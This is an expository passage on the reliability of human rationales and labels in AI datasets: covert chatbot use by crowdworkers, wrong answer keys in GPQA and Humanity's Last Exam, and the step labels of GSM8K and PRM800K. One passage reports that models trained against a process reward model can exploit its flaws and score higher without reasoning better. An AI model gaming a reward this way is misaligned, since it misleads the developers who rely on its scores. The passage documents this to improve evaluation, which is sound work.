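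The researchers trained a classifier on 128 of the old summaries and 320 that ChatGPT wrote from the same instructions. It was right about 99% of the time on summaries it hadn't seen. GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, had caught only six of ten ChatGPT summaries. The classifier rated 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as more likely than not to be synthetic, and 15 (33%) as at least 98% likely. The researchers therefore estimate that workers used a model for 33–46% of the new summaries. Because the sample is small, the margins of error widen that range to 20–61%.

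The researchers also logged keystrokes, which the classifier didn't use. Workers had pasted text into 41 of the summaries, though some had only pasted parts of the abstract. The stricter setting flagged 10 of the 13 pasted summaries that shared little wording with the abstract, and none of the five typed summaries. This supports the estimate, but five is too few to rule out false alarms, and a worker can also retype a model's answer.

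### Asking workers not to, and making copying harder

Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) repeated the task on Prolific and published the research in 2025 as *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*. They estimated that 33–35% of the 161 workers who had no instructions about AI used it. They then split another 720 workers into nine groups to test ways of preventing AI use.

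The researchers asked some workers to summarise the abstract in their own words, an indirect request not to use a model. They asked others directly not to use ChatGPT or other AI models and warned them that they would be monitored. For some groups, the researchers also made copying harder by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste. The table shows the classifier's estimate of model use in each group.

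| Request | No obstacle | Abstract as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

On average, the direct request lowered estimated use by about six percentage points, and each obstacle lowered it by about seven. The indirect request made no significant difference. Combining the direct request with either obstacle cut use by a little over 40%.

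The direct request may have discouraged workers from admitting they used a model more than it discouraged them from using one. Among workers with no obstacle, it cut the share who said they had used AI from 15.8% to 3.0%, while the classifier's estimate of the share who had fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. Each group had only about 80 workers, so these figures are rough. But across all the groups, 31 workers left near-certain signs of model use, such as finishing faster than anyone could read and type, and only 11 of them admitted it, even though the researchers had promised that nobody would lose pay for being honest.

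Disabling copy and paste also prevents requesters from checking for pasted text. Both obstacles have presumably weakened since 2023. While the researchers were writing up their results, ChatGPT gained the ability to read images, and other tools began to let people call a model by selecting text on the page.

The summaries flagged as synthetic were better by one measure, keeping 40% of the abstracts' key terms, compared with 31% for the others. They were also much more alike, with a similarity score of 45.6 out of 100, compared with 27.1. Asking workers directly not to use a language model lowered the retention of key terms by 5.8%, perhaps because workers became wary of reusing the abstract's wording. None of the interventions significantly changed how varied the summaries were.

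Workers who said they had used a model spent 21.9% less time on the task. That is a modest saving if writing is the slowest part, but some may have spent time editing what the model wrote.

### What participants and researchers report

In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Alvero asked about 800 Prolific participants whether they used language models to answer open-ended survey questions, and about 34% said they did. Fewer than 10% used them very often, according to Zulkey's *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (2024). The most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts, and many also turned to AI when instructions were unclear. Requesters can clarify their instructions without having to identify who used AI.

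Zhang and colleagues also compared model-written answers with answers people gave in three studies from before ChatGPT. People's answers were more concrete and emotional, and included more dehumanising language about political and racial groups. The models' answers were more positive and more alike. A researcher studying prejudice would therefore find less of it in model-written answers.

*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* provides more recent evidence, from the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants in three studies from mid-2025. Despite deterrents, about 9% submitted text that they had evidently not typed themselves. The tasks differed from those used in 2023, and the method misses anyone who retypes a model's answer, so the lower figure isn't evidence that model use has fallen. The participants who were detected did better than the others, by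 up to 1.5 standard deviations, so a bonus for quality could reward people who outsourced their answers.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Most were in language processing or related fields, and more than half worked in Europe. Of the 100 who had paid crowdworkers for free text, 44 had noticed workers using language models. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed it, perhaps because they were better at recognising it or had run more studies. People who worry about the problem were probably more likely to answer the survey.

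Among the 44 researchers, the most common clues that a worker had used a language model were an AI-like style and suspiciously fast work, each mentioned by 28. Only five used automated detectors. Most of the 44 had expected the problem, and 31 had taken precautions, usually warning workers not to use language models. Ten had disabled copy and paste.

Researchers also differed in how they handled suspect answers. Twenty-five excluded them, 12 kept them with a label, and six kept them without special treatment (some did more than one). Seventeen rejected workers' submissions, which could mean that someone who simply wrote fluently went unpaid. Datasets built this way may contain an unknown share of model-written text even when their makers knew about the problem. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

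### How much of this applies to rationales

None of these studies measured how often workers use models to write rationales. Both studies by Veselovsky and colleagues measured model use in summaries, Zhang and colleagues asked about survey answers, and Velutharambath and colleagues asked researchers about free text in general. A 100-word summary of a medical paper is tedious to write, but CoS-E's explanations are so short that opening a chatbot may not be worth the trouble. Workers would have more reason to use a chatbot for ECQA's long explanations.

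*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) describes a collection that did include rationales. Mechanical Turk workers judged whether one text was factually consistent with another and wrote a short explanation. To discourage the use of chatbots, the requesters disabled right-clicking and the keyboard shortcut for copying. They still rejected 1,163 of 2,363 submissions, mainly because the explanation was meaningless, contradicted the label, was repeated for other items or copied one of the texts. Some workers evidently got around the block on copying or retyped the text. The requesters didn't estimate how many explanations came from models, and their reasons for rejection mostly applied to bad writing, which a model could help a worker avoid.

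AI use is also harder to detect in short explanations. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) notes that existing detectors are meant for long texts, but finds that patterns across all of one person's answers can reveal AI use. This approach might work for rationales, since workers often write many of them, as the e-SNLI workers did.

### Scores that rise when annotators follow a model

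If workers secretly use models, a developer who trains on their explanations is partly training on the output of an unknown model while paying for human work. The explanations may be good, but if the model makes the same mistake on many similar items, different workers will submit that mistake and it will look like a consensus.

Hidden model use also distorts evaluation. Suppose a model's explanations have an average overlap of 0.30 with explanations people write and 0.60 with those another model writes. If a third of the "human" explanations in a test set secretly came from that other model, the measured overlap is:

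- ⅔ × 0.30 + ⅓ × 0.60 = 0.40

The evaluated model now seems more human-like, although its explanations haven't changed.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found that annotators who saw GPT-4's suggested labels chose labels much closer to GPT-4's than annotators who worked alone did. Both groups read 200 quotes from conversations in New York about health and vaccines, and chose which of 20 themes applied. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 when measured against the majority choices of annotators who worked alone, and 0.79 when measured against those of annotators who had seen its suggestions as text. The suggestions saved no time, though annotators who saw them also had to rate them.

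A worker's secret use of one model can probably raise the scores of other models too. Llama 3.1 scored 0.44 against labels from people who worked alone but 0.62 against GPT-4's labels.

Suggestions also changed the conclusions the data seemed to support. Unaided annotators applied "Basing decisions on data" to 4 quotes, while those who had seen the suggestions applied it to 19. The five annotators unanimously accepted 38% of GPT-4's choices when the interface highlighted them in advance, up from 8% without suggestions. A requester who saw only the higher agreement might mistake it for better work. A filter that keeps answers resembling someone else's, like the one for web-page excerpts, would likewise favour workers who used the same model.

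### Explanations that models draft and people check

Requesters could instead use models openly, having a model draft each explanation and paying people to check it. Explanations that people write without a model are often poor, as CoS-E and the 1,163 rejected submissions show, and raters often preferred GPT-3's explanations to those of CoS-E's workers. Checking should also be easier than writing for someone who knows the subject but struggles to put reasons into words. Of the 120 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues when AI use was acceptable, ten mentioned having people verify model-written drafts.

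The argument for putting human judgment first has also weakened. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-labeling tasks from 14 political science studies, using 13 language models, 165 crowdworkers and themselves as annotators. Recent models agreed with the three researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another, while crowdworkers agreed with the researchers much less. Models also tended to disagree on the texts that divided people. The study compared only labels, and a model can choose the right label but give a bad reason for it.

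Model-written explanations can make annotators more accurate. In *Closing the Loop* (2023), annotators decided whether social media posts were sponsored, some with explanations from ChatGPT. Legal experts who had the explanations agreed with one another more and identified every post that disclosed its sponsorship. But every group with explanations also agreed more with the model's predictions. For posts that disclose nothing, it is hard to tell whether annotators agree more because they are more accurate or only because they are following the model.

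*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) gives more reason for caution. The study used 100 questions from CommonsenseQA and Social IQA, a similar set of questions about social situations. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against the correct answer and one wrong answer to each question. People read one or both arguments about an answer, then rated how plausible it was from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

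| Answer | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, Social IQA | 4.10 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Wrong, Social IQA | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| Correct, CommonsenseQA | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| Wrong, CommonsenseQA | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

A supporting argument raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point but lowered the ratings of correct ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people doubt it. However, the ratings without arguments came from different people in an earlier study, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, and some of the differences may reflect who took part.

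Comparing arguments for and against avoids that problem because both sets of ratings come from the new study. On questions that require no expertise, ratings were 0.6 to 1.1 points higher with the supporting argument than with the opposing one. On Social IQA, wrong answers with an argument in their favour scored slightly higher than correct answers with an argument against them.

This doesn't refute the case for drafts, because the raters judged answers and didn't check or correct explanations. But it suggests that checkers will be more inclined to accept a wrong answer if they read a fluent defence of it. Careful people may be susceptible too, since annotators in Schroeder and colleagues' study who saw suggestions failed comprehension checks no more often than those who didn't.

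Requesters could have checkers commit to an answer before seeing the draft, so that they at least notice when the draft contradicts their answer. Also showing an opposing argument is less clearly an improvement. With both arguments, wrong answers scored about the same as with neither, but correct answers scored around 0.7 points lower.

None of these studies compared checked drafts with explanations that people wrote unaided. A requester could collect both for the same items, and could plant drafts with known errors to see how many the checkers catch. Even if checked drafts were better for training, an evaluator measuring how closely a model's explanations resemble people's would still need explanations written without a model.

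## GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam: expert explanations written for bonuses and prizes

GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, two widely used tests of AI models, recruited specialists to write difficult questions, answer them and explain the answers, because ordinary crowdworkers could not write or check questions this hard. The explanations are mainly meant to help other experts check the answer key. Both tests also rewarded writers for questions that others got wrong. This is risky because people and models also get a question wrong when its answer key is mistaken.

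### Paying writers for other people's answers

GPQA, which Rein and colleagues released in 2023, consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each question was tried by two experts in its field and three skilled non-experts who could search the web. According to the benchmark index LabIndex, the experts averaged 65% and the non-experts 34%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options.

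Writers earned bonuses when the expert validators answered correctly and when the non-experts failed. Suppose a writer earns $30 per question, plus $25 for each expert who gets it right and $10 for each non-expert who gets it wrong (these amounts are invented).

| Question | Experts who answer correctly | Non-experts who fail | Writer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and hard | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | $110 |
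| Sound but easy | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 | $80 |
| Wrong answer key | 0 of 2 | 3 of 3 | $60 |

The non-expert bonus rewards difficult questions, but a writer can also earn it with a wrong answer key or a question too vague to answer. The expert bonus discourages this, since other specialists are unlikely to reach the same wrong answer. It also discourages questions so specialised that only the writer could answer them. Neither bonus pays for the explanation directly, so a writer could earn both with a good question and a careless explanation.

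The scheme works only if the non-experts try. One of GPQA's creators writes in a post on an NYU website that non-experts got large bonuses for correct answers and averaged more than 35 minutes per question. Pay averaged almost $100 an hour, and the dataset cost about $120,000, excluding the creator's own salary. The creator roughly estimates 30 minutes to write a question, 15 minutes for each expert and 20 for each non-expert, which comes to two hours, or about $200, per question.

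### Answer first, then read the explanation

GPQA's expert validators answered each question before seeing the writer's answer and explanation, so their answers were an independent check on the answer key. When they disagreed with the key, the explanation could then help them work out whether they or the writer had made the mistake.

GPQA reports, from a reading of all the validators' responses, that in 25% of the cases where an expert disagreed with the question writer, the expert acknowledged or described their own mistake. Adding a quarter of the 35% disagreement to the original 65% agreement gives about 74%, GPQA's estimate of the share of sound questions before any filtering. Some of the remaining 26% may also be sound, because experts don't always recognise or admit their mistakes.

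Researchers mostly use a stricter subset, GPQA Diamond. A question could qualify only if both experts answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear mistake. According to the NYU post, between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions are sound, and the share is probably near the top of that range. It would be lower if experts often picked the writer's option for the wrong reason.

The second route into Diamond seems to have been common. LabIndex gives expert accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%. If that figure covers both validators on every question, about 37% of the questions had one validator who initially answered wrong. Keeping those questions depended on what that validator wrote after seeing the answer. This is weaker evidence than two independent correct answers, because a persuasive explanation can also convince an expert whose original answer was right.

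This procedure caught an error in one physics question but did not correct it. The first validator answered incorrectly, called this "a careless mistake" and praised the question. The second pointed out that the question attributed a mathematical property to quantum states when it belongs to quantum channels, the processes that change them. By then the question could not be revised, because the requesters allowed only one revision, after the first validator's review. According to the post, the question also had an error in a formula, which neither quoted comment mentions. A physicist told GPQA's creators that the intended answer was still identifiable.

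### A prize for defeating the models

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI organised Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions across many fields. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a prize pool of $500,000. Writers could submit a question only after leading AI models had tried it and failed.

The Center for AI Safety's call for questions, *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, offered prizes for quality and novelty, as well as co-authorship. It encouraged submissions from people who had at least five years' experience in a technical job or were at doctoral level, and asked them to avoid trick questions. According to Scale AI, the organisers narrowed 70,000 trial questions to 3,000 for the first release.

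Expert reviewers examined the questions that had passed the model test and the writers' rationales, but their instructions said they didn't have to fully verify a rationale if that would take more than five minutes. Because the questions were meant to be at the limits of expert knowledge, a reviewer who stopped at five minutes could probably tell that a rationale was relevant and well written, but would often have to trust its calculations or its account of the literature.

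GPQA's validators spent longer than HLE's reviewers and had to produce an answer themselves. HLE's reviewers could start from the writer's solution, which is quicker but makes them more likely to accept a plausible mistake. In the earlier experiment, a supporting argument made wrong answers seem more plausible, which suggests that this risk is real, though the participants weren't reviewing specialist questions.

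### How the model test selects wrong keys

If a question's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly or makes a different mistake from the writer's will fail it. A model passes only if it gives the writer's wrong answer, so a test that keeps only the questions models fail will keep most questions with wrong keys.

Let e be the share of submitted questions with wrong keys and f the share of correctly keyed questions that the models fail. If the models fail every question with a wrong key, then:

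- share of wrong keys among surviving questions = e / [e + (1 − e) × f]

Suppose 50 of 1,000 submissions have wrong answer keys and the models fail 20% of the other 950. The test keeps all 50 faulty questions and 190 sound ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%. If reviewers then reject half of the faulty questions and none of the sound ones, about 12% of the remaining questions still have wrong keys.

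The problem gets worse as models improve. If they fail only 5% of the sound questions, 51% of the questions that reach review have wrong answer keys. These numbers are invented, but the effect doesn't require dishonest writers or even a high error rate. Writers also have less reason than usual to recheck an answer when several strong models disagree with it, because that disagreement was required for entry.

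GPQA's bonus for questions that non-experts get wrong has a similar weakness, since non-experts are also marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. The difference is that GPQA's experts had to answer the questions independently. A question with a wrong key could enter the Diamond set only if at least one expert chose the keyed wrong option and the other either chose it too or conceded a mistake.

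### The FutureHouse audit and the organisers' reply

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which develops AI tools for scientific research, published an audit of HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes the audit, which used independent experts and Crow, an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. Peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

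The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives a more exact figure of 29%, which would be about 93 questions. An answer that contradicts the literature isn't always wrong, because published papers can be mistaken or describe different conditions. Still, a fair exam question shouldn't have an official answer that the literature contradicts, unless the question makes clear why.

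Phan and colleagues replied by estimating that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers across HLE and 18% on a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. With only one reviewer, the estimate was 25%. The number of reviewers matters because a single expert who disagrees with the answer key may be wrong, as GPQA's validators sometimes admitted they were.

That could explain part of the gap between 18% and 29%, but the two estimates also cover different questions and use different standards. When a panel discusses the writer's rationale and reaches agreement, it may correct a reviewer's mistake or persuade a reviewer to drop a valid objection. Even by the organisers' lower figure, experts dispute nearly one answer in six.

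*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that a close review of 99 HLE physics questions found 16 with incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. The researchers had selected text-only questions that required an exact answer and several steps of reasoning, so the rate may not apply to the rest of HLE's physics questions. During labeling, they also dropped 11 of the 90 questions in their main study, some because the questions were ill-posed or inconsistent and three because the questions relied on invented laws of physics that were not fully specified.

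### Corrected versions

The organisers expected to find errors and ran a bug bounty, ending on 21 March 2025, that paid people to report significant problems. They later announced HLE-Rolling, a version they could keep updating. FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted questions, HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

The largest correction came in February 2026. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, sorted all 2,500 questions into three groups:

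- 668 that they accepted unchanged
- 1,143 that they revised and then accepted
- 689 whose validity they could not settle

Outside experts first judged the problem, answer and rationale separately. Several AI models then attempted each question eight times, and the researchers compared their answers with the answer key. In-house experts made the final decision, accepting a question unchanged only if its problem and answer seemed sound. For questions that looked repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections, and in-house experts chose between them or combined them.

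The 1,143 answers were not necessarily all wrong, because some questions had an ambiguous problem, a missing condition or a formatting error. The uncertain group includes questions that depend on unusual assumptions or need a specialist the team lacked, and many of those may be fine.

Eight models scored an average of 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original problem or answer was faulty. If nearly all of the overall gain came from those faulty questions, they would make up about a quarter of the questions scored. That share is well above the organisers' figure of 15.4%, but it includes badly written problems as well as wrong answer keys.

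The gains call for some caution because they aren't completely independent of the models being measured. Zhai and colleagues used model answers to help identify suspect questions and sometimes to suggest repairs. If a model's mistake influenced a corrected answer, similar models would score higher for making the same mistake. Experts had the final say, which should limit this effect.

By October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed the original HLE as a legacy test and used a newer version, HLE-Diamond, in its main index. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes HLE-Diamond as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Scores on "HLE" from different years may therefore come from quite different sets of questions.

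### Did the rationales expose errors?

A written rationale can show that something is wrong even when the final answer looks reasonable. A reviewer can see that a calculation ending in 12 conflicts with an answer key of 15 without solving the problem. If the writer assumes a temperature that isn't in the question, the reviewer can see what information is missing.

Zhai and colleagues used rationales as a secondary check for contradictions and unstated assumptions. Ten of the 19 defect types in their classification concern the rationale, including circular reasoning, rules applied outside the field where they hold, and arguments that look correct but contain subtle errors. A reviewer with five minutes might notice a contradiction between the rationale and the answer key, but would be much less likely to notice a subtle error in a long derivation.

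A bad rationale doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, either. Someone can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, just as a GPQA validator can choose the right option for the wrong reason, so Zhai and colleagues judged the answer separately. The rationales probably made their audit easier, but the team didn't compare reviewers with and without rationales. The clearest evidence that rationales help comes from GPQA, where experts who had already committed to an answer could identify their own mistakes in hindsight.

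### Wrong keys and scores near the top

A few wrong keys hardly matter when models score 30%, but they matter a great deal when models score 90%. If e is now the share of wrong keys in the finished test, a model's score is:

- score = (1 − e) × accuracy on sound questions + e × rate of matching wrong keys

If 15.4% of the published answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 84.6%, while a model that had memorised the published answers would score 100%. HLE's organisers kept some questions private to detect memorisation, but a very high score on the public questions could also be a sign of it.

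A model can also score above the ceiling without memorising answers. The GPQA paper points out that some of the writers' mistakes are predictable, such as typing errors and common misconceptions, so a model can infer what the writer meant and choose the expected option. A better score above the ceiling may therefore partly measure skill at guessing writers' mistakes.

HLE differs in this respect because its entry test removed questions on which the models' answers matched the answer key. Any errors left in the key are therefore ones that the models of the time didn't predict. Newer models might predict more of them, but they would find fewer predictable errors than on a test without this screening.

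Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard on 1 September 2026 with 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 with 94.70%. Vals AI no longer adds new models to the leaderboard because scores have levelled off. Diamond has 198 questions, so the top score equals 189 correct answers, and the gap between first and third place is only one and a half questions.

Estimates of the number of faulty questions are larger than that gap. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) compares models' results on each question with their overall ability, and flags six of 165 Diamond questions as probably having the wrong key. According to LabIndex, the research group Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of the 198 questions, or roughly 16, may be invalid. If that is right, the leading model, which missed nine questions, must have matched the key on at least seven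 invalid ones, while guessing on all 16 would match about four. The model may have predicted the writers' mistakes or seen the answers in training, or some of the "invalid" questions may still have an identifiable answer.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that in four older benchmarks, including the arithmetic set SVAMP, the share of faulty questions was also larger than the share that frontier models reportedly got wrong. On such a test, correcting a mistake may raise a model's score, but it lowers the score if the mistake matched an error in the answer key.

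## GSM8K and PRM800K: human solutions and step labels for mathematical reasoning

The explanations in GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam mostly help people check an answer key. In mathematics, developers have also trained models directly on people's reasoning. OpenAI released two well-known datasets for this. GSM8K (2021) has 8,500 grade-school word problems with worked solutions, and PRM800K (2023) has about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps in model-written solutions.

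### Worked solutions from paid writers

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, describe how they collected GSM8K. Freelancers from the job site Upwork wrote the first thousand problems and solutions, and the data-labeling company Surge AI then expanded the collection. The researchers gave the writers seed questions generated by GPT-3, which they could use unchanged, adapt or ignore. The instructions asked for solutions that were as descriptive as possible and told writers not to reuse settings or templates. To enforce the rule against reuse, the researchers measured the similarity between problems and gave the writers feedback. The paper doesn't report what the writers earned.

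Other workers then solved every problem again, and the researchers repaired or discarded any problem on which the answers differed. In a second round on a smaller subset, workers still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that this is the share of problems with serious errors or ambiguities, and say that more may contain subtle errors.

This check compares only final answers, so a solution can pass with little explanation. In one problem, Jeff and Brad divide $100, and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. The worked solution starts by dividing 100 by 5 and omits the only difficult step, which is adding Jeff's four shares to Brad's one to get 5.

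The solutions were still useful for training. A GPT-3 model with six billion parameters solved 20.6% of problems when trained to write out the steps, but 5.2% when trained to give only the answer.

Cobbe and colleagues also trained a *verifier*, a model that estimates whether a solution is correct. A model trained on the human solutions wrote 100 new solutions to each training problem, and the researchers labeled each one right or wrong by its final answer. The verifier was trained on these labels, then used to select the highest-scoring of 100 solutions to each test problem. With the verifier, the six-billion-parameter model did slightly better than a model about 30 times larger trained only on the human solutions.

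The model therefore learned how to write out its reasoning from people's solutions, but nobody checked the reasoning in the solutions used to train the verifier. A solution that reached the right number through faulty logic counted as correct.

### What the step labels mean

PRM800K contains human labels for individual solution steps. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had a model based on GPT-4 write solutions to competition problems, one step per line. Labelers marked each step positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers used these labels to train a process reward model, which estimates how likely each step is to be correct.

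The paper defines "neutral" in two ways. The main text uses it for ambiguous steps, such as a poor suggestion that is technically valid. In the appendix on labeling instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and a positive step also makes progress. Under the second definition, a neutral step is harmless but doesn't advance the solution, and labelers should mark a step negative if they find it misleading.

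The full instructions, which OpenAI published with the data, told labelers that they should be able to verify a good step in about 30 seconds. Labelers were to mark a step bad if they needed pencil and paper to check it, even if it was true, because the model hadn't explained it well enough. A reward model can learn from such labels to prefer reasoning that is easy to follow, but it can't learn to distinguish a false step from a true one that is too terse, because both have the same label.

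Labelers could also give a positive label to a sensible step that didn't lead to the answer, as long as it wasn't obviously a dead end, because OpenAI wanted models to learn to recover from failed attempts.

Labelers had some discretion over when a solution stopped making progress and started stalling. For example, a solution that finds the last digit of 2<sup>10000</sup> might list the last digits of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Under the instructions, the first few counted as progress and later ones as stalling, but labelers could decide where between 2<sup>6</sup> and 2<sup>10</sup> the change came. A reward model trained on many labelers' judgments presumably learns something like their average opinion.

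### Stopping at the first mistake

In the second phase of collection, which produced about 95% of the labels, labelers stopped marking a solution at its first negative step. OpenAI's documentation includes a 16-step solution to the problem of finding the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of the numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000. The labeler marked the first two steps neutral and the third negative, because the third factors 200,000 incorrectly. The next ten steps factor 20! correctly but have no labels.

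Lightman and colleagues stopped there partly to control costs and partly to simplify the comparison between step labels and labels based only on the final answer. A reward model can learn from these data how far a solution was sound and where it went wrong, but much less about what a good step looks like after a mistake, such as noticing the mistake and going back. That is a serious gap for newer models, which often reconsider their own work.

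Which step counts as the first mistake can also depend on the instructions. In one of their examples, a solution to x² + x = 0 states that if x is not 0, one can divide by x. It then gives the answer x = −1, omitting the solution x = 0. The division step is acceptable because it contains nothing false, so the mistake is in the answer. A teacher might instead mark the division step as the mistake because it leaves out the case x = 0.

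### Choosing the labelers and the solutions

Before joining PRM800K's second phase, labelers had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The researchers mixed more test questions into the later work and removed labelers whose quality fell too far. This screening gives a reward model a more consistent standard to learn, but it also builds any mistakes or preferences in the researchers' labels into that standard.

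Labelers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them towards one method. They mostly labeled solutions that were wrong but convincing. In each of ten rounds, the researchers ranked solutions with their best reward model so far and sent labelers the highest-scoring ones with wrong final answers. Each of these contained at least one mistake that the reward model had missed, so labeling it should teach the model more than labeling one with an obvious mistake.

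In a simulation with a large reward model in place of the labelers, a similar selection method was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random. The researchers couldn't afford to repeat the comparison with people.

Only 13% of the solutions in the second phase ended correctly, compared with 85% in the first. The reward model was therefore trained on many persuasive mistakes but probably few solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning, since solutions were selected by their final answer. The labelers could also see that most solutions ended in a wrong answer, which gave them a reason to keep looking until they found a step to mark as wrong. They would usually have been right to do so, but they may have been more likely to give a doubtful step a negative mark than if it had appeared in a correct solution.

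### Turning step scores into one score

To compare whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores:

- solution score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A solution's score is the product of the probabilities that each of its steps is acceptable. Suppose a reward model gives the four steps of a solution probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.90 of being positive, and gives the third step a 0.30 probability of being neutral. If only positive steps count as acceptable, the solution scores 0.46. If neutral steps count too, the third step's probability rises to 0.90 and the solution's score to 0.69, so it beats a rival with a score of 0.60 that it would otherwise lose to.

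The choice made little difference. When solutions were scored by the product of their step scores, the reward model's picks were correct on 78.2% of test problems if neutral counted as acceptable and 77.4% if it didn't. Using the lowest step score instead gave 77.6% and 77.8%.

Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying the step scores also puts longer solutions at a slight disadvantage. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.60, while twenty give 0.36, even if the longer solution only explains the same argument in more detail.

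### Process and outcome supervision in 2023

Training on step labels is called *process supervision*, and training on final answers is called *outcome supervision*. Uesato and colleagues had earlier compared the two on grade-school problems and found little difference in final accuracy. Lightman and colleagues tested each reward model on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams by having it pick the best of 100 solutions per question. The process model's picks were right 72.9% of the time, the outcome model's 63.8%, and the most common answer 61.3%.

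The two models had learned from different solutions, and the outcome model had about ten times as many. To make a fairer comparison, the researchers trained smaller models on a shared set of solutions, using their large reward model to provide both step labels and outcome labels. Process supervision did better at every amount of data. They think Uesato and colleagues found no advantage because that team had collected fewer step labels.

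These reward models only chose among finished solutions. Using a reward model to train the model that writes the solutions is riskier. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained this way can exploit flaws in the reward model and score higher without reasoning better. For example, if steps labeled neutral in PRM800K counted as acceptable, a model might learn to restate the problem in safe, easily checked steps.

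### Experts disagree more on harder problems

For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people with doctoral-level expertise find the first error in 3,400 solutions by 12 models. The experts had to pass an exam and complete a tutorial. They hesitated over competition problems, so the researchers gave them reference solutions, which Lightman and colleagues had avoided doing.

At first, three experts judged each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and, if necessary, a fifth until three gave the same result. The researchers discarded about 30% of solutions, mostly because no three experts agreed. The table covers only the solutions they kept.

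| Source of problems | Right answers with a faulty step | First three experts agreed on a faulty solution | First three experts agreed on a sound solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 18.8% | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Judging solutions by their final answers, as GSM8K's verifier training did, is therefore fairly safe for easy problems but much less so for hard ones. These figures come from 2024 models, and current models presumably make fewer such errors on the same problems. The test also excludes disputed solutions, which are probably the hardest to judge, so it has fewer ambiguous cases than the task it represents.

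Zheng and colleagues trained a small model on PRM800K and compared it with five published reward models at finding errors in solutions. Scores combine accuracy on faulty and sound solutions. The PRM800K model averaged 56.5, and the others averaged between 26.6 and 42.1. But o1-mini, a general reasoning model, scored 87.9 with only a prompt and no special training on PRM800K.

One of the weaker models was trained on automatic labels. These estimate a step's quality from how often a model gets the right answer when it finishes the solution many times from that step. A wrong step gets a good label if the model often still reaches the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reports that such labels are noisy and depend heavily on which model finishes the solutions. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a reward model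 trained with additional large-scale step supervision had the best overall score on ProcessBench, while one trained on pseudo-labels did very badly.

### Labeling every step

For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts label all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The problems came from recent mathematics competitions, and most required more than a short answer. Labeling, including three rounds of review, took more than 500 hours, or at least 16 minutes per step on average.

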